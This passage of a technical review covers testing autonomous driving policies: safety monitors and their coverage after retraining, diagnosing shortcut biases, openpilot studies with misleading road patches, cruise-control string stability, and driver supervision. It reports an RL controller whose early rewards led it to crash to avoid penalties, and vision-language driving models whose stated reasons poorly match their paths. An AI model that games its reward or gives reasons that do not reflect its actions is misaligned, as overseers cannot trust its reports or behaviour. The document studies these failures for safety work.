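A monitor also needs a way to get the car moving again after stopping it. *AutoAgent0* added manoeuvres such as reversing or steering around a blockage to a version that could only brake, and the success rate rose from 74% to 83%. Collisions also rose, from 0.05 to 0.145 per route, because the car was moving again.

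False alarms look less troublesome on simulated routes full of hazards than they would be on a real road. On one benchmark in the *Argus* study, UniAD committed about 14 violations per kilometre, so many alarms were bound to be correct. If a much better policy committed one violation every 10,000 km and the monitor took over needlessly once every 100 km, about 99% of takeovers would be needless.

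Needless braking, which drivers have reported to regulators, can cause a crash. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) warns that holding a car still can expose it to traffic from behind. In its simulations, letting the held car creep forward when the space ahead was free halved the number of scenes in which the following vehicle ran into it. The following vehicles replayed recorded drives and could not react, so real drivers would avoid some of these collisions. In a Level 2 car, an attentive driver may respond to a hazard that the monitor misses, but has little chance of preventing a sudden needless stop. This is a reason to set a higher threshold for automatic braking than for a warning.

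### How a safer controller can make the car less safe

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, SAFECOMP 2022) shows that calculating a car's crash rate from separate tests of its controller and monitor can give the wrong answer. For example, if the controller creates one dangerous situation every 1,000 km and the monitor misses 10% of them, the calculation predicts one crash every 10,000 km. If this method were reliable, developers who retrained the controller would only need to measure again how often it creates dangerous situations.

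Suppose a controller creates 100 dangerous situations over some distance. The monitor handles 80 of them, such as slow vehicles straight ahead, and misses 20, such as vehicles approaching from the side. Its coverage, the share of crashes it prevents, is 80%. Further training then removes 60 of the 80 situations the monitor handled. The monitor still misses 20 of the remaining 40, so its coverage falls to 50%. The car crashes as often as before, even though the controller creates 60% fewer dangerous situations.

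The car becomes less safe only if training also adds failures that the monitor misses. If these rise from 20 to 25 while the total number of dangerous situations the controller creates falls from 100 to 45, the car crashes 25 times instead of 20.

Terrosi and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator. They trained a controller by reinforcement learning and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor used laser measurements and ordinary code to estimate the distance and relative speed of obstacles, and braked if the car was getting too close. Each saved version drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations. A trip ended at the destination or at the first crash.

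The researchers then replayed each trip with the same commands and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the hazard, so the researchers would not have known whether the monitor could handle it. The table compares the second and fifth versions of the controller.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
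|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version was safer than the second at every level of traffic without the monitor, but less safe at every level with it. With twice the vehicles, the fifth version caused 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. The crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per km, while those it failed to prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20. A developer who reused the second version's coverage would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate with the monitor by 39%.

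The increase in normal traffic is only about 4% and could be due to chance. All five versions came from one training run, so the study cannot show how often training has this effect. The fifth version was safer than the first, both with and without the monitor. Even the best controller crashed about once every 3.4 km in normal traffic. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and do not expect the figures to apply to real cars.

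The experiment also allowed the monitor to prevent crashes but not to cause them. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, although some may have been early warnings of a real hazard. With full control of the brakes, the monitor would have stopped the car often and might have caused rear-end collisions. A controller that learned bolder but safe manoeuvres could trigger more of this braking.

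Developers who retrain a policy need to test it together with its monitor after every change, which takes far more driving than testing the two separately. They may also have to redesign the monitor to detect the failures that remain after retraining.

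## Explaining why a driving policy failed

A monitor can predict a failure without identifying its cause. To choose a repair, developers need to know what the policy was responding to. They usually find out by changing one thing the policy may rely on and checking whether its driving changes.

### Steering at the next route point

Policies in the CARLA simulator often receive their route as a series of points in the centre of the lane. Many of these policies were good at returning to the lane after drifting out of it, which is unusual for policies trained by imitation. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that they recovered by steering towards the next route point.

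When the researchers replaced the point with a plain command, such as "turn left", the policy completed 56% of the route, down from 84%. When they forced a car out of its lane, its planned path led towards the point.

If a car is 1 metre left of the lane centre and the next point is 30 metres ahead, driving straight at the point will bring the car back to the centre, even if the policy cannot find the lane in the image. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, however, a straight line between two points 30 metres apart passes about 2.3 metres inside the lane centre, so a car with 0.85 metres to spare on each side would leave its lane. Jaeger and colleagues observed policies failing in this way, cutting turns and entering the opposing lane.

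Removing the point made the driving worse because the policy had no other reliable way to recover, so the repair had to provide one. The original network averaged its image features over the whole scene, which discarded much of the information about where things were. The researchers kept that information and added training images from shifted and rotated cameras. They also corrected a second hidden bias, in which a policy slowed down because it averaged the plans for stopping and going when both were plausible. With both biases corrected, their policy scored 11 points more than the best earlier method on a benchmark of long routes.

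### The bias after its repair

The diagnosis correctly identified the shortcut but only part of its cause. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tested a successor of the repaired policy and found that it still steered towards route points. If the next point lay in an adjacent lane, the car turned aggressively towards it and ignored other vehicles and obstacles, even in clear weather and light traffic. If the point was behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the policy failed to plan a coherent path.

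Nguyen and colleagues attributed the failure to where the point entered the network. It was combined with the processed scene only at the end, by a small component with too little capacity to weigh one against the other. Removing this component and supplying the point earlier raised the driving score from 34.1 to 40.7 on 36 long CARLA routes. Supplying three points instead of one raised it to 42.1, but this gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. The same change gave a clearer improvement on Bench2Drive, from 87.3 to 89.3. The cars also left their route more often, because they no longer steered sharply back to the next point.

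The software that runs a test can have the same bias. In Bench2Drive, a standard controller turns a policy's planned path into steering. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that this controller also calculates the steering angle towards the route point, and uses that angle instead of the policy's whenever it is smaller or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, it replaced the policy's angle in more than half of all frames.

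In a test of two research policies on ten routes, disabling this behaviour cut UniAD's driving score from 53.4 to 19.8 but hardly changed VAD's, which went from 52.4 to 52.5. A program that used no camera input and drove towards the route points at 5 metres per second scored 48.6. Much of the steering came from the controller, so examining UniAD's network would not have explained its lane recovery.

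### Changing a scene until the action changes

An altered-scene explanation, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, is the smallest change to a scene that changes the policy's action. For a scene x, the task is to

find the x′ that minimises distance(x, x′), subject to policy(x′) ≠ policy(x)

When researchers look for a change to raw pixels that would alter a driving policy's decision, they often find a faint pattern that means nothing to a person. They therefore usually restrict the changes to properties such as the position of a vehicle or the colour of a traffic light.

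In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) made changes of this kind by hand. Their policy had learned by imitating a rule-based driver in CARLA. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of camera images, so the researchers could move one object and leave everything else as it was.

In one test, an obstacle blocked the car's lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass. The researchers rotated the car a little at a time. In all four scenarios, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees, even though traffic was still coming. The rule-based driver that produced the training data had started to turn only when the road was free, so the policy had learned to use the car's angle as the signal to go.

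A car can end up turned and facing oncoming traffic through its own driving if a vehicle appears after it has started to pull out. A failure in that position is therefore still relevant, even if the position was missing from the training data and any policy might fail there.

Other changes showed that the policy was reacting to traffic cones rather than to whether its lane was blocked. When the researchers moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the policy still swerved as if the site were in its own. When they removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, it planned to drive straight on. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the small variety of obstacles in CARLA, so the finding may not apply to policies trained on real roads.

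### Removing or repairing one part

Another test removes something the policy may rely on and measures what changes, as de Haan and colleagues did with different sets of inputs in Atari games. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, remove one detected object at a time from a planner's internal representation and measure how far the planned path moves. A large shift shows that the planner relies on the object, but not whether it should. They therefore also estimate whether the object could physically affect the car, based on its position, speed and type. Leaving out a term for differences between environments, the score is

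suspicion = I × (1 − ρ)

where I is the object's influence on the path and ρ is its physical relevance, both between 0 and 1. If a vehicle ahead has an influence of 1 and a relevance of 0.9, the score is 0.1. A roadside object with an influence of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.05 scores 0.76.

In tests on SparseDrive, a research planner, relevant road users moved the planned path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average. In some frames, though, an irrelevant road user moved it as far as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant ones changed the standard open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem. A hand-written rule estimates relevance, and it could give a low value to a parked van even though a careful driver would slow down in case the van hid a pedestrian.

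In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced all camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same location, which included the road layout but not the current traffic. On NAVSIM, this matched or beat leading methods with access to the current scene. Performance dropped much more on Bench2Drive and another benchmark, RealEngine. A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a policy responds to other vehicles.

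*EponaX* (2026), a paper by researchers at the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, compares two versions of a driving policy on a real car. The version that received the car's current action as an input started moving successfully in only 13.3% of attempts. Without that input, the success rate rose to 91.5%, and driver interventions fell from 63 to 8. This is strong evidence that the input caused the stalling, a fault that earlier researchers had found in simulated cars trained by imitation. However, the version without the input scored slightly lower on a benchmark.

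Fixing the suspected cause of a failure can also test whether the diagnosis is right. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) attributes some closed-loop failures to planned paths that end in a sensible place but whose shape the car cannot follow well. Correcting the shape without moving the endpoint improved the overall score of all six policies tested. The gains tended to be larger for policies whose plans broke the limits of vehicle motion more often, which is expected if the diagnosis is right.

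### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affect the policy's output. The simplest version calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. This can miss important pixels. Suppose a braking command rises from 0 to 1 as a red patch brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At full brightness, a small change to the patch has no effect, so the map would mark the patch as irrelevant.

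Integrated Gradients, a common method, avoids this by starting from a baseline b, such as a black image, and moving gradually to the real image x:

influence of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of the output for pixel i along the way

In the example, the slope is 2 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the patch gets credit for the whole command.

*TuringPAI* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients to compare two versions of a driving model. The attribution maps for both versions highlight similar objects, but one also highlights a vulnerable road user at the front left. The paper says only that this may indicate an additional cue. That caution is appropriate because the map alone cannot show that the car would drive differently without that person.

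*SPHINX* (2026) tested its heat map directly by masking the regions it highlighted in 13 frames in which a car was turning, then running the policy again. The steering changed clearly in the early and middle frames, while masking random regions left it almost unchanged. Near the eighth frame, masking made little difference because the overall shape of the scene required a hard turn. This result supports the map for one short sequence but does not show how often such maps are right.

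*Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) reports that heat maps from three planners with six cameras contain a signal that predicts planning errors. A monitor could use that signal even if nobody knew why the errors occurred.

### Rules from failing and passing scenarios

The methods above explain one decision at a time. After a search has produced many failing and passing scenarios, a learning algorithm can summarise the conditions in which failures occur. A decision tree does this by repeatedly splitting the scenarios on one variable, each time choosing the split that best separates failures from passes.

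The simplified braking system from the section on simulation testing shows what such a rule looks like. It starts braking 2.5 seconds after the pedestrian sets off, so at speed v it hits the pedestrian if the starting distance is less than

2.5v + v²/16

A decision tree might learn that the system fails if the speed is above 12 metres per second and the distance is below 39 metres. Every scenario that fits this rule fails, but the rule misses other failures, such as a car that starts 45 metres away at 14 metres per second and needs about 47 metres to stop. The rule also leaves out the cause of the failures, the late reaction, because reaction time was not among the variables.

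*Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem et al., ICSE 2018) describes an algorithm that alternates between searching for failures and learning a decision tree, then concentrates the search on regions where the tree predicts failures. On an industrial vision-based system, it found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than a search without the tree, and it gave engineers a description of the dangerous conditions.

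*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to software updates. The method searches for scenarios in which two versions of the InterFuser driving system behave differently, then describes them using the RuleFit algorithm, which turns each path through a set of decision trees into an if-then rule and fits a weighted sum that keeps only the most informative rules. Engineers can then see the conditions under which an update changed the driving, though they still have to find out why.

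### Features inside the network

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the first network's activity as a list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, such as a red light.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, examined the internal features of a small driving policy that uses one camera. Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which identified whether the route went left, right or straight on with 98.3% accuracy. This result is less impressive because the policy receives the route command as an input. The camera image, alone or in combination with other inputs, accounted for about a third of the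 variation in the features.

The more demanding test examined whether a feature's response to an image predicted its effect on braking. The researchers edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which features responded. Separately, they increased those features by hand and measured whether the policy braked harder. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response and its effect on braking was 0.17, so the response explained only about 3% of the variation in the effect.

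A developer therefore can't assume a feature that responds to red lights makes the car stop at them. All the tests were also open-loop, so it is unknown how changing a feature would affect a whole drive.

### Reasons stated in words

Some newer driving models write down a reason before they plan a path, such as slowing for a pedestrian on a crossing. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on the reason. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version. Even a harmless rewording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

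effect = shift after changing the meaning − shift after a paraphrase

The table shows three models on the same 349 real driving events. The effects are percentages of the average shift when the researchers blanked the cameras. The last column counts only cases in which the model had stated that it would move left or right.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Path ended on the stated side |
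|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path usually matches its stated direction, but rewriting the decision changes the path less than deleting the text does. The two may match because the model derives both from the same inputs, including a driving instruction. A match between a reason and an action is therefore not enough to show that one led to the other. For a fourth model, ORION, which researchers tested on other data, reversing the stated decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

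NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models show the opposite pattern. Rewriting the decision has a larger effect, but the path ends on the stated side only about half the time, which is no better than chance. This may partly be because the measure is based only on the side where the path ends. A car that moves slightly left within a lane that bends right can still end up on the right. The AutoVLA paths were easier to classify, at least on a second data set, where the typical left and right endpoints were 7 metres apart.

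Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak, but they compare it with the effect of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme change. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, a difference of more than half a lane's width. The text clearly affects this model's driving, even though it describes the driving poorly.

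The researchers also erased the object given as the reason in a model's output and ran the model again. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from moving right around a truck to moving left, but its path stayed almost the same.

According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model can learn to ignore the reasons it writes because planning directly from the image is easier than writing a reason and then planning from it. Several groups are trying to prevent this. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes the reasons in its training data from the internal records of the rule-based planner that produced the example path. Those reasons accurately describe how the planner chose the path, but a network can still learn to copy the reason and the path separately. *Do Vision-Language-Action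 Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses a trained critic to reward faithful reasoning. A model could learn to score well with the critic without using its reasons, so developers would still need to edit the text and check whether the path changes.

### Explanations that look right and are wrong

People tend to accept an explanation that matches how they would drive. Suppose an image-based policy reacted to traffic cones as the earlier policy did. Its heat map would highlight the cones in front of an obstacle, and an engineer might conclude that the policy had recognised the obstacle. Moving the construction site to the other lane would show that this conclusion was wrong.

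Interventions can mislead too, so they need a control. Masking part of an image adds an unfamiliar patch, which may itself change the steering. *SPHINX* used random masks as a control. Manalu and colleagues used paraphrases, and also discarded edited images that still contained traces of the erased object, such as the red glow of a tail light.

If removing an object from the scene doesn't change the car's behaviour, that is weaker evidence about what the policy responds to than a change would be. For example, when two pedestrians are crossing, the car still brakes if either one is removed, although the policy may be responding to both.

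Altering a scene or removing an input gives the most direct evidence of why a driving policy failed, because it shows how the driving changes in response. Heat maps have passed only small checks, so they are more useful for suggesting which input to remove next. A rule describing which scenarios cause failures is easy to check by running new scenarios that fit it. The link between a model's internal features and its braking is too weak to support a diagnosis on its own, and the reasons a model gives for its driving need to be tested separately for each model.

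### What a crash recording would have to contain

All of these checks require running the policy again on the same input. After a crash, investigators would need the exact version of the software and its network weights, along with the camera images as the network received them. They would also need its other inputs, such as speed, recent motion and route instructions, and anything it had carried over from earlier frames. Some policies, such as the one in *EponaX*, generate a path from random noise, so the recording would also have to include the random numbers.

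The recording should store the policy's plan separately from the final steering and braking commands. Otherwise investigators could blame the network for something a controller did, or credit it with a controller's steering, as happened with UniAD.

Investigators would first replay the unaltered recording through the policy. If the policy does not reproduce its original plan, some input is missing and further tests would be unreliable. If it does, investigators can remove a road marking or a vehicle from the images and see whether the plan changes. This explains a single decision, but to find out whether a different one would have prevented the crash, they would have to rebuild the scene in a simulator, which could introduce its own errors.

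Some developers already record much of this. The cars in *Improving While Deployed* (2026) save 60 seconds of data whenever the driver takes over, half of it from before the takeover. The data include synchronised sensor recordings, the model's outputs and the driver's corrections. If the driver never reacts in a crash, something else would have to trigger the recording, such as the impact itself.

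Without the network weights, outside investigators can only drive a similar car past the same place, or past a copy of it on a test track. They can change the scene and watch what the car does, but a later software update may have removed the behaviour they are looking for.

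## Tests of assembled systems: road markings, lines of traffic and supervising drivers

Some failures appear only when a working controller interacts with something outside it, such as a road surface, a line of other cars or the driver supervising it. Testing the controller alone misses these failures, just as testing each SafeDrive feature alone would have missed the conflicts between features.

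### Misleading road surfaces

In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested whether a misleading patch of road surface could make openpilot leave its lane before a driver could respond. They used an average driver reaction time of 2.3 seconds. On two recorded highway drives, at 126 and 105 km/h, the car crossed the lane boundary after 0.9 and 1.0 seconds. In a driving simulator, at 72 km/h, it took 1.3 seconds. At 126 km/h, the car would travel about 80 metres before an average driver began to correct the steering, 1.4 seconds after it had left its lane.

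Because the software limits how fast the steering can turn, a single misread image at 72 km/h moves the car sideways by only about 0.3 millimetres before the next image arrives. The car leaves the lane because the error persists from image to image while the car's movement changes what the camera sees.

This study used no physical car or road. For the recorded drives, the researchers redrew each image to match the car's new position, much as comma.ai's training simulator did, and such redrawing can itself affect a network. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a larger study by the same group, included a real car, but only for part of the chain.

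| Test | What was real | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | The original images, but not the car's movement | Left the lane in at least 97.5% of cases, after 0.9 s on average |
| Driving simulator | openpilot's software | Hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time |
| Car with dummy obstacles | The car and its emergency braking, but not the misleading surface | Hit the obstacle in 10 of 10 trials |

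In the last test, the researchers fed a recorded trace of the fault into the car. The result is evidence that emergency braking may not rescue a car that is steering wrongly, but it is not evidence that a real camera would misread a real surface. There were also only ten trials. If the car's safety features prevented one collision in four, all ten trials would still end in a collision about 6% of the time.

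The surfaces were designed for the 2020 version of openpilot, on open roads with no car close ahead. comma.ai has since replaced both the driving model and the steering controller, and Jiao and colleagues reduced the sideways movement by making the older version respond to its own uncertainty. The studies show that a lane-centring system can fail faster than a person can react, but they are therefore weak evidence about current products.

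Tests of production cars found large errors on roads that nobody had tampered with. In *OpenLKA* (2025), a collection of recordings from such cars, heavy rain and standing water weakened lane detection so much that a car moved more than 1 metre to the right. A car of typical width centred in an American highway lane crosses the line after moving about 0.74 metres. In another case the system failed to detect worn edge lines, and glare from the road surface also caused problems.

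The rest of the system affects whether such an error matters. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) reports that where lane markings were missing, some cars still found the right line, while others lost it or followed a different one and went far off course. Some cars' planning software corrected the mistake. A Ford Mach-E stayed in its lane where the markings changed, and the researchers suspect that it followed the left line, which had not changed. A test of lane detection alone would have missed this difference between cars.

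### Lines of cars on adaptive cruise control

When a car slows for a moment, the car behind it has to slow too. A line of cars is string stable if the disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line. Engineers treat the disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. For each frequency, they divide the size of the following car's change in speed by that of the car ahead. For string stability, this ratio must not exceed 1 at any frequency.

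The ratios by which successive cars amplify or reduce a slowdown multiply along the line. If the lead car slows by 2 m/s and each follower amplifies the slowdown by 10%, the tenth follower slows by 2 × 1.1¹⁰ = 5.2 m/s. If each follower instead reduces it by 10%, the tenth slows by 0.7 m/s.

The hand-written cruise-control rule from the start of this article can fail this condition. It sets the acceleration to k₁ times the error in the gap plus k₂ times the difference in speed. Suppose the desired gap grows with speed, so that the car stays h seconds behind the one ahead. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give the general condition

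b² − c² ≥ 2a

where a, b and c are the changes in acceleration for each unit of gap, own speed and the leader's speed. Here a = k₁, b = −(k₁h + k₂) and c = k₂, so the condition becomes

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

The earlier example had gains of 0.1 and 0.5 and a desired gap of 45 metres at 30 metres per second, which is 1.5 seconds. The left side is 0.225 + 1.5 = 1.725, so the line is unstable. Only oscillations with a period longer than about 38 seconds grow, and they grow by less than 1% per car, too little for a passenger to notice. A gap of 1.75 seconds gives 2.06 and makes the line stable. A rule that keeps the same distance at every speed has h = 0, so the line is unstable whatever the gains are.

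Real systems also respond late, which makes stability harder to achieve. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers behind a lead car for more than 1,200 miles. They fitted the same kind of rule, with a delay, to each car's driving at its shortest and longest following settings. All 14 combinations were string unstable. With the fitted values, the left side of the condition above is between 0.30 and 0.89, far below 2, so the systems would have been string unstable even without the delay.

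They then put seven identical cars in a line behind a lead car on a test road. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each following car braked harder than the one ahead, until the last had slowed by 25 mph and its cruise control switched off because it had dropped below the system's minimum speed. This is an average growth of about 23% per car. (Korbmacher and colleagues give the final disturbance as 19 mph, which is the increase over the original 6.)

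The model fitted to pairs of cars had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph. Tests on pairs therefore showed the instability but understated its effect on a longer line.

In an earlier study, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) tested a 2015 electric car and found that its cruise control was string unstable, but simulated lines of moderate length still damped some disturbances instead of amplifying them. A short test could therefore make an unstable system look stable if it used a slowdown that the line damps.

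Later measurements mostly agree. Korbmacher and colleagues review a 2020 test in Sweden in which five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond and were string unstable. A 2021 test of ten cars in Hungary had the same outcome. In a test with seven cars on public roads, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. Longer time gaps helped in some tests. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial systems are not string stable because manufacturers favour smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the systems slow to respond. But the newest tests of commercial cars in their review date from 2021, so this conclusion may not hold for cars sold in 2026, especially those with learned speed control.

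Lines of human drivers are unstable too. In a 2008 experiment, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Korbmacher and colleagues think that commercial cruise control is often less stable than human driving. Gunter and colleagues, who did not compare the two, left open the possibility that it is more stable.

Each car in these lines followed the car ahead smoothly, roughly as its designers wanted. The designers did not intend the growing wave, and nobody could have found it by riding in a single car. A manufacturer that wants to prevent it has to specify how the cars should behave in a line of traffic.

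### Trained controllers on a Tennessee motorway

A cruise control that damps stop-and-go waves could help the cars behind it even if few cars have one. In a 2018 experiment on a circular track, one specially controlled car among about 20 greatly reduced the waves. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tried the idea with 100 cars in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville.

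Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the policy that most of these cars used. They trained it in a simulator where it followed recorded highway drives, with simulated human drivers behind it. The policy went through five versions.

| Version | Main terms of the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid penalties and left very large gaps |
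| 2 | Added a point per step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Crashes and large gaps continued; traffic as a whole saved no fuel |
| 3 | Counted the fuel use of the 24 cars behind as well | No crashes, 20% more miles per gallon overall, but always the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | Added a small penalty for large gaps | Reasonable gaps, 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5 (used on the road) | Added a penalty for departing from a target speed | Reasonable gaps, 23% more miles per gallon |

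The first reward contained only penalties, so a run that ended early in a crash could score higher than one that continued. Knox and colleagues' preference check would detect this flaw. The third version also used a longer time horizon, so the wider fuel term may not be the only reason the crashes stopped.

The version used on the road changed the speed and gap settings of the car's own cruise control by electronically pressing the buttons on the steering wheel. It could not brake or accelerate directly. Working through the cruise control left the manufacturer's safety functions in place and let the policy run on many cars, but made control less precise. After test drivers complained about comfort, the researchers also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average speed.

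The network that did best in congestion cut speeds by 27.5% in free-flowing traffic, so the combined controller switched to a second network above 60 mph. In a simulation based on recorded congestion, with this controller in 4% of the cars, fuel economy rose by 9.1%, much less than the 23% in the table. This suggests the benefit depends heavily on the traffic.

The road results are harder to interpret. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, used 276 roadside cameras to follow every vehicle on a four-mile stretch. The traffic waves persisted, as the researchers had expected given the small share of controlled cars. In one wave, two cars with active controllers reduced the disturbance. It grew again as four cars with inactive controllers passed through, and then several active cars reduced it again.

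Lee and colleagues call this an anecdote. They also note that there was an area of high fuel use on 16 November where all the controllers were off, and that no similarly large area appeared the next day, when more were on. But traffic differs from day to day, and drivers may have switched the controllers off because the traffic was already bad. The paper does not report an overall fuel saving from the road test. Korbmacher and colleagues say the trained controller improved traffic flow, which is a stronger claim than these observations support.

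Drivers had the controllers switched on 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on the 17th. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to more reliable data connections and to drivers growing more comfortable with the system. In simulations, the policy was always in control.

### Why a reliable assistant is hard to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating tasks in industrial plants and aircraft can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over. The operator then gets little practice at the task but must suddenly perform it in situations the automation could not handle. Watching for failures is also difficult, and Bainbridge cited laboratory research in which even motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half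 an hour when very little happened.

A Level 2 car relies on its driver to supervise it and correct its errors. Suppose one assistant makes a dangerous error every 10 hours, and its driver, who has learned to expect errors, fails to correct one in 1,000. An uncorrected error then occurs every 10,000 hours. Suppose a better assistant makes a dangerous error only every 500 hours, but its driver has stopped expecting errors and misses one in ten. An uncorrected error then occurs every 5,000 hours, twice as often. The better assistant is safer only if its driver misses fewer than one error in 20.

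These figures are invented, and Bainbridge's argument does not establish how quickly attention declines as errors become rarer. If attention declines slowly, a more reliable assistant still makes the car safer. Developers therefore have to measure how well drivers supervise a system, and do so again when the system improves.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track study in which 76 drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large bag, to which the automation did not respond. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed, although they were looking at the object. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and reminded inattentive ones to watch the road.

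The drivers had apparently seen the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. The test track may have encouraged that belief, since people tend to assume that researchers will keep them safe, and each driver faced only one hazard. The result is strong evidence that a driver can look at a hazard and still not intervene, but for these reasons the 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers fail on real roads.

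Drivers who decide to intervene need time. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after the car signalled them to do so. Nothing urgent was happening, so the slowest drivers could probably have been much faster. The automation was also higher-level, so drivers were allowed to do other things. But even the fastest response took longer than openpilot took to leave its lane in Sato and colleagues' tests, where the car gave no warning.

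### What the dashboard tells the driver

Many cars show on the dashboard whether they detect the lane lines. A driver could use this display to decide when to pay closer attention, if it changes when detection gets worse. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using about 11 hours (39,800 seconds) of ordinary driving in 13 models from three manufacturers.

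They had no record of what each car's software really detected, so they compared three imperfect signals for every second. One was the dashboard display. Another was the confidence of a separate vision system watching the same road, and the last was whether the driver steered unusually hard within the next three seconds. Their statistical model assumes that the lines are either easy or hard to detect at each moment, and that the three signals make independent errors. The probability that all three indicate a problem is then

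π × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ + (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

where π is the share of seconds in which the lines are hard to detect, s is each signal's chance of indicating a real problem and f its chance of a false alarm. The other seven combinations have similar formulas, and the model chooses the seven unknown numbers that best match how often each combination occurred.

By this estimate, the display showed a problem in 47% of the seconds in which the lines were hard to detect, compared with 80% for the separate vision system. In half of the longer periods when the separate system had low confidence, the display never changed. The manufacturers differed widely in how often their displays showed a problem.

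The estimate assumes that errors are independent, which cannot be tested with these data. The eight frequencies must add up to 1, so only seven are independent. The model has seven unknowns, so it can fit well even if the assumption is wrong. For example, low sun could mislead both cameras at once. A car's own camera may also have seen the lines clearly when the other system did not, in which case the display correctly stayed unchanged.

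Yang and colleagues therefore looked at how the cars moved. When the display reported no problem, the separate system had low confidence and the driver was not actively steering, lane position varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two signals agreed. This supports the view that many of the unreported problems were real. Some of the difference may come from the roads, since worn markings and difficult bends can occur together.

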